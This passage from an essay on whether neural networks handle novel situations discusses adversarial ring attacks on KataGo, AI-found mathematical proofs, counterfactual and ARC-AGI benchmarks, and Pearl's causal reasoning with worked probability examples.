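Adding some rings to the training data helps only partly, because rings come in so many varieties. A ring can be large or small, the group inside it can be safe or doomed, and each side can have more or less room to manoeuvre. Ten such differences with two options each would give 1,024 varieties. Tseng and colleagues found that people hardly notice the differences between the attackers' rings and can defend against all of them about equally well. KataGo's networks did not generalise smoothly from one variety to another. People seem to have learned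 something more general, perhaps only that a ring has an outside.

So "mastery" can mean winning almost every game against opponents who play to win in the usual way, or having no weakness that an opponent can easily exploit. KataGo has the first kind. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), observers had thought even one win would be a success for him. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, not by a trick. But by the second standard, none of the KataGo versions that Tseng and colleagues tested had mastered Go.

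Fjelland's concession was therefore too generous in one respect. Even in a world of only stones on a grid, a network's tacit knowledge can lack something that amateurs know. But Fjelland's explanation does not fit this failure. Understanding a ring of stones does not require a body or a childhood, and the board position contains all the information KataGo needed. A better explanation is that KataGo trained against a single opponent that shared its weaknesses.

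People may also have weaknesses that nobody has found, since no researcher can train a program against a grandmaster for millions of games while his play stays the same. KataGo had been in use for about three years before anyone discovered the ring attack. But a person who lost a ring would probably be careful with the next one, while KataGo's weights stay the same from game to game. Tseng and colleagues suggest programs that keep learning while an opponent is attacking them, which would give them something like this advantage.

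### New theorems in 2026

Mathematics also has fixed rules, but mathematicians care most about problems that nobody has solved. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers, written by an unreleased model, that solve open problems in most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) counts 372 problems out of about 4,000 that the model attempted. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a program might find by trying many cases. Most of the rest are general proofs.

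One of the results is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps for two tables with n rows and n columns, so doubling n means eight times as much work. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the results in computer science and related fields, includes a method with an exponent of at most 9/4 instead of 3, so doubling n means at most about 4.8 times as much work.

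Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply at particular moments. The conjecture says that such focusing cannot last, so at a typical moment the waves are much less concentrated than in the worst case. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019, and in 2025 Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case of the related Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction.

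The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Its main tool is an auxiliary differential equation that the model constructed. Mathematicians often solve hard problems by introducing an object that the original question does not mention but that makes the answer easier to reach. Finding the right object is usually the difficult part, and there is no rule for where to look.

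The same announcement included a proof by OpenAI's system that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of "true" or "false" for each of its variables. It says, roughly, that in the worst case the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most researchers believed it, and hundreds of papers assumed it.

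Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that a known formula for estimating how many primes lie below any number x is off by at most about √x times the logarithm of x. That is a far smaller error than mathematicians could otherwise prove. Alpöge published it in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The proof has 17 million lines, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day using several checking programs.

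### Whether the proofs only recombine familiar cases

The proofs refute the common criticism that networks only recombine familiar cases, if this means that a network can only give answers resembling those in its training data. No training text contained a proof of local smoothing in every dimension. The result on the exponential time hypothesis is especially clear evidence, because a system that repeated the general opinion in its training data would have kept assuming that the hypothesis was true.

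Every proof, whether by a person or a network, is a recombination in the sense that each step applies a known rule of logic to earlier statements. If the word covers whatever Riemann's successors were trying to do for 167 years, then a critic who says that a network only recombines has not identified anything it cannot do.

The results also have limits. OpenAI's model produced complete solutions to about 6% of the 4,000 problems it attempted in the October release. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and that 14 others had needed repairs, which they call normal at the frontier of mathematics. Alpöge played a large part in proving the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together,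 and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

### Proofs and situations

A defender of Fjelland can accept all these results. Fjelland describes the idealised world as a mathematical one, so on his view we should expect deep learning to succeed in mathematics. Lean can check a proof without information about who wrote it, who will read it or why anyone cares, but no comparable tool can check whether a speaker at a memorial dinner waited long enough before replying.

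An automatic checker greatly increases what an unreliable system can achieve. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The checker discards the failures, which use up only computation. Without a checker, someone would have to find the roughly five correct proofs among the 500. Someone who must act on a single answer, as people usually must in everyday life, has only a 1% chance of getting a correct one.

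The same kind of technology can prove famous theorems and still lose to a weak Go player, because a mathematical system needs to succeed only once, while a Go program can lose a whole game through one bad judgement. The proofs are therefore good evidence of what networks can achieve at their best, but little evidence of how reliably a network would handle an unfamiliar situation where a mistake matters.

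But finding the proof is the difficult part, and the checker does not do it. If a proof needs 20 steps and there are 100 ways to continue at each, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences to try, and a program choosing at random would never find the right one. Even a 1% chance of success would take great skill. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result in the October release took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's normal computation, which they think rules out 10,000 agents working on one problem.

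Fjelland's distinction between narrow AI and AGI also fits these systems less well than it fitted AlphaGo. AlphaGo could only play Go, so its success could not count as progress towards generality. Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write letters and discuss their problems, though its success in mathematics does not show that it handles those other tasks well.

People still do some of the work that the defender would call human. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that a checker can confirm a proof, but experts have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. Experts also want to know why a theorem is true. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge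 called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, reported in November 2026 that mathematicians were racing to simplify proofs by AI.

Fjelland agrees with Polanyi that scientific knowledge depends on skills that nobody can learn from textbooks alone, and that beginners learn them from someone who already has them. This view is harder to reconcile with the proofs. Polanyi was thinking mainly of experiments, but mathematicians also learn from their teachers which approaches are worth trying. OpenAI's models learned from text and practice, without such a teacher, and still acquired enough of this skill to find proofs that experts had missed.

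## Tests built to differ from the training data

A new theorem is certainly absent from a model's training data, but researchers cannot be sure of this for most questions. Developers of large language models rarely publish the data, and nobody could read all of it. Researchers who want to know how a model handles unfamiliar cases therefore build tests that should differ from the data whatever it contains. They write new puzzles and keep them secret, change familiar problems so that a remembered answer will be wrong, or ask about events after the training cut-off, the date when the developer stopped collecting text.

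Once someone publishes a secret puzzle, the puzzle and people's solutions to it can end up in the next model's training data, which researchers call leakage. A puzzle can also leak without being published, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers means sending the puzzle there. Even if a puzzle never leaks, developers can train a model on thousands of similar ones, so the model has seen that kind of puzzle before.

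Altering a problem may make it harder as well as less familiar, for example by making the numbers larger. A lower score then does not show which change caused it.

Questions about recent events cannot have leaked into the training data when researchers write them, but next year's model will have been trained on the answers, and a model with a web browser can look them up today. Many recent events are also much like earlier ones. An exam paper from June 2026 resembles the one from June 2025, so a good mark on it is evidence that a model can handle new questions of a familiar kind, but not that it can handle new kinds of question.

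### Familiar problems with something changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and other language models familiar tasks under changed rules. For example, the models had to play chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start, and add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10.

Base 9 has no digit for nine, so people write nine as 10. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, one adds 7 and 2 to get nine, writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so the answer is 100, whereas in ordinary arithmetic it is 89. Anyone who understands carrying can do this with a little care, but someone who has only memorised ordinary sums will write 89.

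The models did better than chance on the changed tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions to check whether the models had understood the new rules. They concluded that the models had some general skill but often relied on narrow procedures that did not carry over.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems from a well-known collection of school word problems into templates, and filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times. Each model's score varied from one version to the next, and most models did worse on average than on the original problems.

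Chance accounts for some of that variation. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Over 50 sets, its scores would range from about 83% to 97% even if changing the numbers in the problems had no effect. Chance cannot explain a drop in the average score, which might instead come from larger numbers in the problems.

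Their other change, which is harder to explain away, was to add a clause that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Such clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65%. This is a small version of Dreyfus's objection about relevance. Schoolbook problems seldom include irrelevant numbers, so using every number is a shortcut that almost always works in the training data.

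Children take the same shortcut. Around 1980, researchers at a mathematics teaching institute in Grenoble told primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most answered with a number, typically 36. The experiment with envelopes and stamps showed that adults also depend on familiar content.

*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) compares people with OpenAI's GPT models on puzzles such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" Some of the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, in which the letter after d might be q, and showed the new order. People did well with both alphabets and better than the models, whose accuracy fell sharply with the shuffled one.

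In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) objected that the shuffled puzzles also require counting along an arbitrary list, which language models do badly for other reasons. When they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run a short program to do the counting, it did about as well as people, so novelty was only part of the cause of the low scores.

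### Chollet's puzzles

All of those altered problems have a familiar original. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, wanted a test whose problems had no such original. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*.

Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough computation or data. Deep Blue's programmers used search and stored games, and AlphaGo's used millions of games of self-play. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what a system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and one learns a game in 10 rounds while the other needs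 10,000, the faster learner is more intelligent, even if both end up playing equally well.

A test of this kind has to use a new rule for every puzzle, give few examples, and assume only knowledge that everyone has, such as what an object is, how to count, and simple geometry. Each ARC puzzle has a few example pairs of coloured grids, with an input and an output in each pair. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input, getting every cell of the answer right.

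One puzzle from the original collection turns a grid of 3 by 3 cells into a grid of 9 by 9. With 7 for an orange cell and 0 for a black one, the first pair is:

```
Input      Output

0 7 7      0 0 0  0 7 7  0 7 7
7 7 7      0 0 0  7 7 7  7 7 7
0 7 7      0 0 0  0 7 7  0 7 7

           0 7 7  0 7 7  0 7 7
           7 7 7  7 7 7  7 7 7
           0 7 7  0 7 7  0 7 7

           0 0 0  0 7 7  0 7 7
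           0 0 0  7 7 7  7 7 7
           0 0 0  0 7 7  0 7 7
```

The sizes suggest that each input cell has become a block of nine cells. Two blocks are empty, and they are in the same places as the two black cells of the input. The other seven are copies of the whole input. So the rule is to replace every coloured cell with a copy of the grid and every black cell with an empty block. If rows and columns count from 0, and i, j, a and b each run from 0 to 2, this is:

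output(3i + a, 3j + b) = input(a, b) if input(i, j) ≠ 0, and 0 otherwise

The rule "always leave the top-left and bottom-left blocks empty" fits this pair just as well. A second pair with gaps in other places rules it out, but other contrived rules still fit both pairs. ARC-AGI is therefore close to a direct test of the Dreyfus brothers' objection about similarity.

### Three versions in seven years

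AI systems made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. GPT-3 solved none, and OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) found in *H-ARC* that people solved 64% of the public evaluation puzzles on average.

ARC Prize (2024), the non-profit foundation that now runs the tests, reported that the record score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's competition. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

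Chollet and his colleagues released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that often combine several rules. Their human testers averaged about 60%, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. The competition's winner that year scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Larger models then improved quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72% at $2.74 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

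ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it by trial and error. The score depends on both success and the number of actions used, which brings the test closer to Chollet's definition. People can solve every game. According to R&D World, the highest score among leading AI models at launch was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

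*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's analysts found that a model was often right about what a single action did but wrong about the game as a whole. Sometimes they saw a model drop a correct hypothesis or keep a wrong one. These are failures to work out an unfamiliar situation, much as a follower of Dreyfus would have expected.

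ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

| | People | An early result | Best by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64% on average | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 60% on average | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | can solve every game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 100%, or 81.2% under stricter conditions |

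ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Several other models also scored 98.5%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the same conditions.

### Why one model has two scores

The two conditions differ in what information the model keeps between requests. A language model keeps information from one request to the next only if the software around it, called a harness, sends that information back. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. With the provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long histories so that they still fit.

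ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning set to "none", but 62.7% with the standard harness and reasoning set to the maximum. What the model could carry forward therefore made more difference than how long it reasoned at each step. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

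Chollet does not think the adapter is cheating. According to The Decoder, he accepts general-purpose settings that were not developed for the test and that any customer can use, provided that the report states the settings and the cost. The adapter is probably also the fairer condition for a comparison with people, because a person playing the game remembers what she thought five moves ago. Measuring progress over time, however, requires scores from the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The proper comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

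To set a human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the players who finished it, which is demanding because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The ARC Prize staff had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even once the machines could win.

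By Chollet's measure of experience within a game, Astra learned faster than people do, but it cost more. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the set's 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the human players received about $12.78 per game attempted and $5 more for each one completed. Astra had also been trained on far more text than any person could read. Chollet's definition counts that text as prior experience, but nobody knows how to measure how much it helps with such games.

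### Learning from the examples in front of it

The claim that networks cannot deal with novelty often rests on the idea that a network learns associations during training and afterwards can only look up the nearest one. This description fits the wolf classifier, which computes y = f_w(x) with fixed weights w, so the link between an image x and a label y never changes.

A language model's weights are usually fixed too, but its input is the whole prompt. When the prompt contains k examples followed by a new case, the model computes:

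y = f_w(x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x)

With in-context learning, the same weights give a different link between x and y for each set of examples in the prompt. Part of the mechanism is fairly simple. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes small components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If a story introduces a Mr Zorvax Pell, the model will give "Pell" a high probability after the next "Zorvax", although no training text contained the name. The model learned how to use new information during training, but it gets the name from the prompt.

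In-context learning normally ends with the conversation, but an agent can save what it learns in files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for this year's competition whose agents test hypotheses about a game a few actions at a time. They record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts for later use, whereas KataGo had no way to use a loss in its next game. The system doesn't train any weights on the test games. It scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using one graphics processor for nine hours without an internet connection.

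### Reasoning before answering

A network that answers immediately does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. This lets it spend more computation on harder problems and break unfamiliar problems into familiar ones. For example, the sum 27 + 62 in base 9 is rare in any collection of texts, and a model that answers immediately is likely to be biased towards 89. But it is common knowledge that 7 + 2 is nine and that nine is written as 10 in base 9, so a model that writes down these steps only has to combine them.

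Long chains of steps are also more likely to fail. If each step is right with probability 0.99, and one mistake ruins the result, a chain of 20 steps succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Checking helps a great deal. ARC puzzles allow a check, because the right rule must turn every example input into its output, but it is weaker than a proof checker because a wrong rule can also fit all the examples. ARC Prize (2025) described the year's main advance as "refinement loops", in which a system proposes an answer, examines it and revises it. In Frieder's system, several agents separately write and test small programs, and another agent then inspects and corrects their work. It scored 87.2% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, using four graphics processors for twelve hours.

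OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1 over four years of larger training runs, and o3 then reached 75.7% within a few months of the first reasoning models. This is good evidence that the earlier models struggled partly because they had to answer immediately.

### Training on the puzzle itself

Some systems do change their weights during the test. If a puzzle has three example pairs, the program can train the network on two, check it on the third, and repeat this with a different pair left out. It can also make more examples by rotating and reflecting the grids, which gives eight versions of each pair, and by swapping colours. Keeping black fixed and rearranging the other nine colours gives 9! (362,880) arrangements, so one pair yields about 2.9 million examples. Most puzzles keep the same rule under these changes, and the network learns from them that direction and particular colours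 don't matter.

The clearest case is CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, which has no training before it is given a puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone. ARC Prize, which gave the work third place in its 2025 paper awards, reported that it solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, depending on the set. It solved only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. It could not have drawn on earlier puzzles, though its designers built in assumptions about what kinds of rule are simple.

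Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on the puzzles in the training and evaluation sets, without the answers to the evaluation puzzles. He notes that every concept needed in the evaluation set also occurs in the training set. His result therefore shows that a network can learn to recombine familiar concepts from very little data, and his 7% on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that it does much worse on puzzles that require more than this.

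### Training towards the test

The same flexibility makes the scores harder to interpret. The 2026 ARC-AGI competitions drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, according to Faisal. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 prize with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, against 24% for the winner a year before. Hidden puzzles and a ban on internet access make leakage unlikely in his case, but developers can still generate any number of artificial puzzles in the ARC format and train on them. Frieder used reinforcement learning on recorded attempts from his own system. After such training, a hidden puzzle differs in its details from the puzzles the system was trained on but is of the same kind.

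One sign of this is that success on one version did not carry over to the next. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and in November a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. The models may have practised grid puzzles and not games. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, so a gap was likely even without practice on the puzzles. The strongest models closed the gap quickly, which fits both explanations.

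The foundation says that ARC-AGI-3, unlike the real world, has fixed mechanics and closed goals, and that it never meant a perfect score to count as proof of AGI. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The foundation is changing the test after a success, but this is not the kind of retreat that Häggström criticised, because it stated the limits of ARC-AGI-3 at launch and accepts the result as real progress. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also calls the model impressive, and says that the key question is how robust its ability is. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

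### Human intuition or human reasoning

When Astra played an unfamiliar game, it wrote down rules. It noted where objects were, how they affected each other and which actions to take in what order, in a shorthand it made up for each game. When ARC Prize let it run code, it also wrote programs. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and for the guards' patrols, and compared its predictions with what it saw.

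Dreyfus and Dreyfus said that people, too, reason deliberately in entirely novel situations, at least in largely cognitive fields. They thought people neither have nor need a theory of what they are doing in social life and manual work. The brothers accepted that rules and features describe deliberate reasoning at least approximately, but they always objected to the claim that rules also describe what an expert does in familiar situations.

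For unfamiliar puzzles, the fair comparison is with human reasoning, because intuition comes from practice and nobody has practised a game invented last week. A network that answers at once is like a person who has to give the first answer that occurs to her, so comparing it with people who have time to think, as many early tests did, is unfair to the network. It would be just as unfair to conclude from Astra's scores that machines have better intuitions than people about new situations, since Astra used hundreds of dollars' worth of computation on each game.

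This also weakens Dreyfus's 1972 complaint that the programmer always did the insightful part by deciding beforehand which features mattered. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program to which the complaint still applies. It has no neural network, searches for short rules using notions such as shape and symmetry that its designers supplied, and solves 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Astra picked out the guards and their patrols without being given a list of what mattered in the maze, then reasoned about them with explicit rules. The network therefore did the part that Dreyfus thought rules could not do.

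A defender of Dreyfus can answer that the maze is an easy case, because everything relevant is on a small grid and nothing corresponds to the obituary of the jockey's mother. That seems right, and it limits what ARC-AGI can show about everyday life. The brothers' division of skills suggests that social situations would be a harder test, but also that such a test would be difficult to write. The brothers observed that when people read a description of a conversation and say after some thought what they would do, their answers are unreliable and change with the wording. If a language model's answers about written social situations change with the wording, researchers will need to give people the same descriptions before counting this against the model.

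## Cause, effect and intervention

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar rules by making moves and watching what changed. This is a simple form of intervention. Fjelland thought that knowledge of causes requires intervention and that a computer without a body cannot intervene.

### Correlations and causes

Fjelland was arguing against enthusiasts for "big data". In 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, had claimed that with enough data, correlations would make hypotheses and causal models obsolete. Others said more cautiously that we usually need to know only what happens, not why.

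Fjelland starts from a rule of John Stuart Mill's. If something happens in only one of two cases, and the cases differ in just one other respect, that difference is its cause, part of its cause, or its effect. The comparison alone doesn't show which, so Fjelland says we should remove the supposed cause and see whether the effect disappears. His example is John Snow, a London doctor during a cholera epidemic around 1850. Among households whose water company drew from a polluted stretch of the Thames, 315 in every 10,000 had a death, compared with 37 in every 10,000 supplied by a rival company. Snow sealed a pump that he believed was infected, and the epidemic ended.

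This example doesn't quite fit the claim that knowledge of causes needs intervention. Snow did not assign households to water companies. He compared people who already had different suppliers, and the difference in deaths was good evidence before anyone intervened. Fjelland also discusses smoking, where researchers could not ask people to start smoking and wait decades to see who developed cancer. They instead compared people with and without lung cancer, keeping everything else as equal as they could. Fjelland accepts that we sometimes have to find causes this way, so we need to know when correlations are enough.

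Judea Pearl has worked on causal reasoning for decades. According to Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he wants machines to reason that malaria causes fever, instead of only finding, as they do now, that the two go together. He expects this could give them human-level intelligence. Fjelland and Pearl agreed that the computers of the time could not answer causal questions. However, a programmer might supply the causal model that Pearl found missing, or a machine might learn one, but a programmer cannot supply a body.

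### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Questions about association concern how likely y is when we see x, which he writes as P(y | x). Questions about intervention concern how likely y is if we make x happen, which he writes as P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions concern a particular case where x happened, and what would have followed if it had not.

A simplified version of Google Flu Trends shows the difference between the first two. People with flu symptoms tend to search for information about flu, so Google's researchers used searches to track the disease. Suppose that half of all weeks are winter weeks, and that searches are high in 80% of winter weeks and 20% of others. Flu rises in 60% of winter weeks and 10% of others, whatever people search for. In 100 weeks, we would expect:

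| Season | Searches | Weeks | Weeks in which flu rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | High | 40 | 24 |
| Winter | Low | 10 | 6 |
| Other | High | 10 | 1 |
| Other | Low | 40 | 4 |

Flu rises in 25 of the 50 high-search weeks (50%) but in only 10 of the 50 low-search weeks (20%). Now suppose Google itself raises searches, perhaps by putting a link about flu on its home page every week. Half of the weeks are still winter weeks, and flu still rises in 60% of winter weeks and 10% of the others, so it rises in 35% of all weeks, as often as before.

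Pearl's adjustment formula gives this result from the table:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here x is high searches, y is a rise in flu, and z is the season. P(y | x, z) is the share of high-search weeks in season z in which flu rises, and P(z) is the share of all weeks that fall in season z. The sign Σ_z means we add the results for both seasons, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. The ordinary probability P(y | x) instead weights each season by its share of the high-search weeks, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. High-search weeks are mostly winter weeks only while people choose for themselves when to search.

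For a cause that does not always produce its effect, Fjelland gives the condition P(E | C) > P(E | not-C), where C is the cause and E the effect. That condition alone would make high searches a cause of flu, since 50% is more than 20%. He adds that everything else must be equal, and Pearl's do(x) is a way to put this requirement into the formula.

The formula predicts the result of an intervention nobody has carried out. It works only if we already know that the season affects both searches and flu and that nothing else affects both, and we cannot learn that from the table. That knowledge is a tiny causal model. Fjelland objected to Pearl that every model simplifies, but this one leaves out almost everything and still gives the right answer. Fjelland has a better reply, which is that someone had to know that searching for flu does not cause winter, and people know such things from living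 in the world.

Experiments do not answer every causal question either. Suppose that in a perfect trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep everyone else from recovering. The results of the trial would be the same. A patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case but not in the second. Whether she would have recovered anyway is a question on Pearl's third level, and to answer it a doctor has to know something about how the drug works.

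### What happened to Google Flu Trends

The real system looked very promising because official figures, which were based on doctors' reports, were one to two weeks old. But in 2013 its estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was twice that of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Fjelland's explanation is that the first version probably included searches that people make in the flu season for other reasons, so it was partly detecting winter rather than flu. Google updated the system, but it never did as well as its early results had suggested, and Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

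Google could use searches to predict flu without assuming that they cause it, just as a falling barometer predicts storms without causing them. But such a predictor can fail when circumstances change. In the simplified example, suppose a new strain makes flu rise in every week of one summer. Searches follow the season, so they are high in only 20% of those weeks, and anyone relying on them would miss the epidemic in the other 80%. Relying on searches is a shortcut, like recognizing wolves by the snow behind them. Someone who knows that searches follow the season can see in advance when the shortcut will fail.

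### Recalling causes and inferring them

Pearl and Dana Mackenzie proposed a "mini-Turing test", in which a machine has to answer causal questions correctly and as easily as a three-year-old. Fjelland agreed with them that computers could not pass it. After the release of ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors made a similar claim in Lund University's *AI lacks common sense*. He holds that a two-year-old is better at causal thinking than AI because young children learn the consequences of their actions by falling over, building with blocks and throwing things.

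Language models now pass the mini-Turing test for everyday questions, such as what happens when you bite a friend. People have written a great deal about such things, and the models may be recalling that writing. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that language models had reached record accuracy on causal benchmarks in 2023 work by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, but that researchers disagreed about whether this was real causal reasoning.

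*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a crystal whose resonance frequency may depend on its temperature. A system could look up the answer in Wikipedia, or it could take measurements, form a hypothesis, change the temperature and see what happens to the frequency. Looking up the answer is of little use when nobody knows it yet.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a collection of more than 200,000 questions designed to test inference without recall. Each question lists which variables, with names like A, B and C, are correlated and which are independent, then asks whether a causal claim must be true.

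Some of these claims can be settled without an experiment. Fjelland writes that correlations cannot distinguish cause from effect, which is true of two variables but not always of three. Suppose that an empty tank and a flat battery are both correlated with a car's failure to start, but not with each other. If the failure caused either of them, we would expect the two to be correlated. They are not, so the empty tank and the flat battery must be causes of the failure. This reasoning assumes that no other variables are involved and that no effects cancel out exactly.

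Early language models were very bad at this. Jin and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true claims that it finds. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, against 20 for random guessing. Models trained on the questions did much better. The best reached 95, but its score fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the claims. A version of GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47 when they changed only the letters, using Z for A, Y for B and so on. These models had learned the wording of the questions more than the reasoning.

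Two years later, reasoning models did far better without training on the questions. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) described a standard method for finding causes from correlations and asked models to follow it. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 when it received all the steps in one prompt and 84 when it received them one at a time. So a language model can infer causes from a list of correlations, at least when it is given the method.

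### CLadder and its hidden patterns

The other well-known test, CLadder, also dates from 2023 and has questions at all three of Pearl's levels. A program writes each question as a short story with a causal diagram and some probabilities, and the answer is always yes or no. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with the same program. GPT-3.5 got 55.5% right, GPT-4 71.0%, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning 94.7%.

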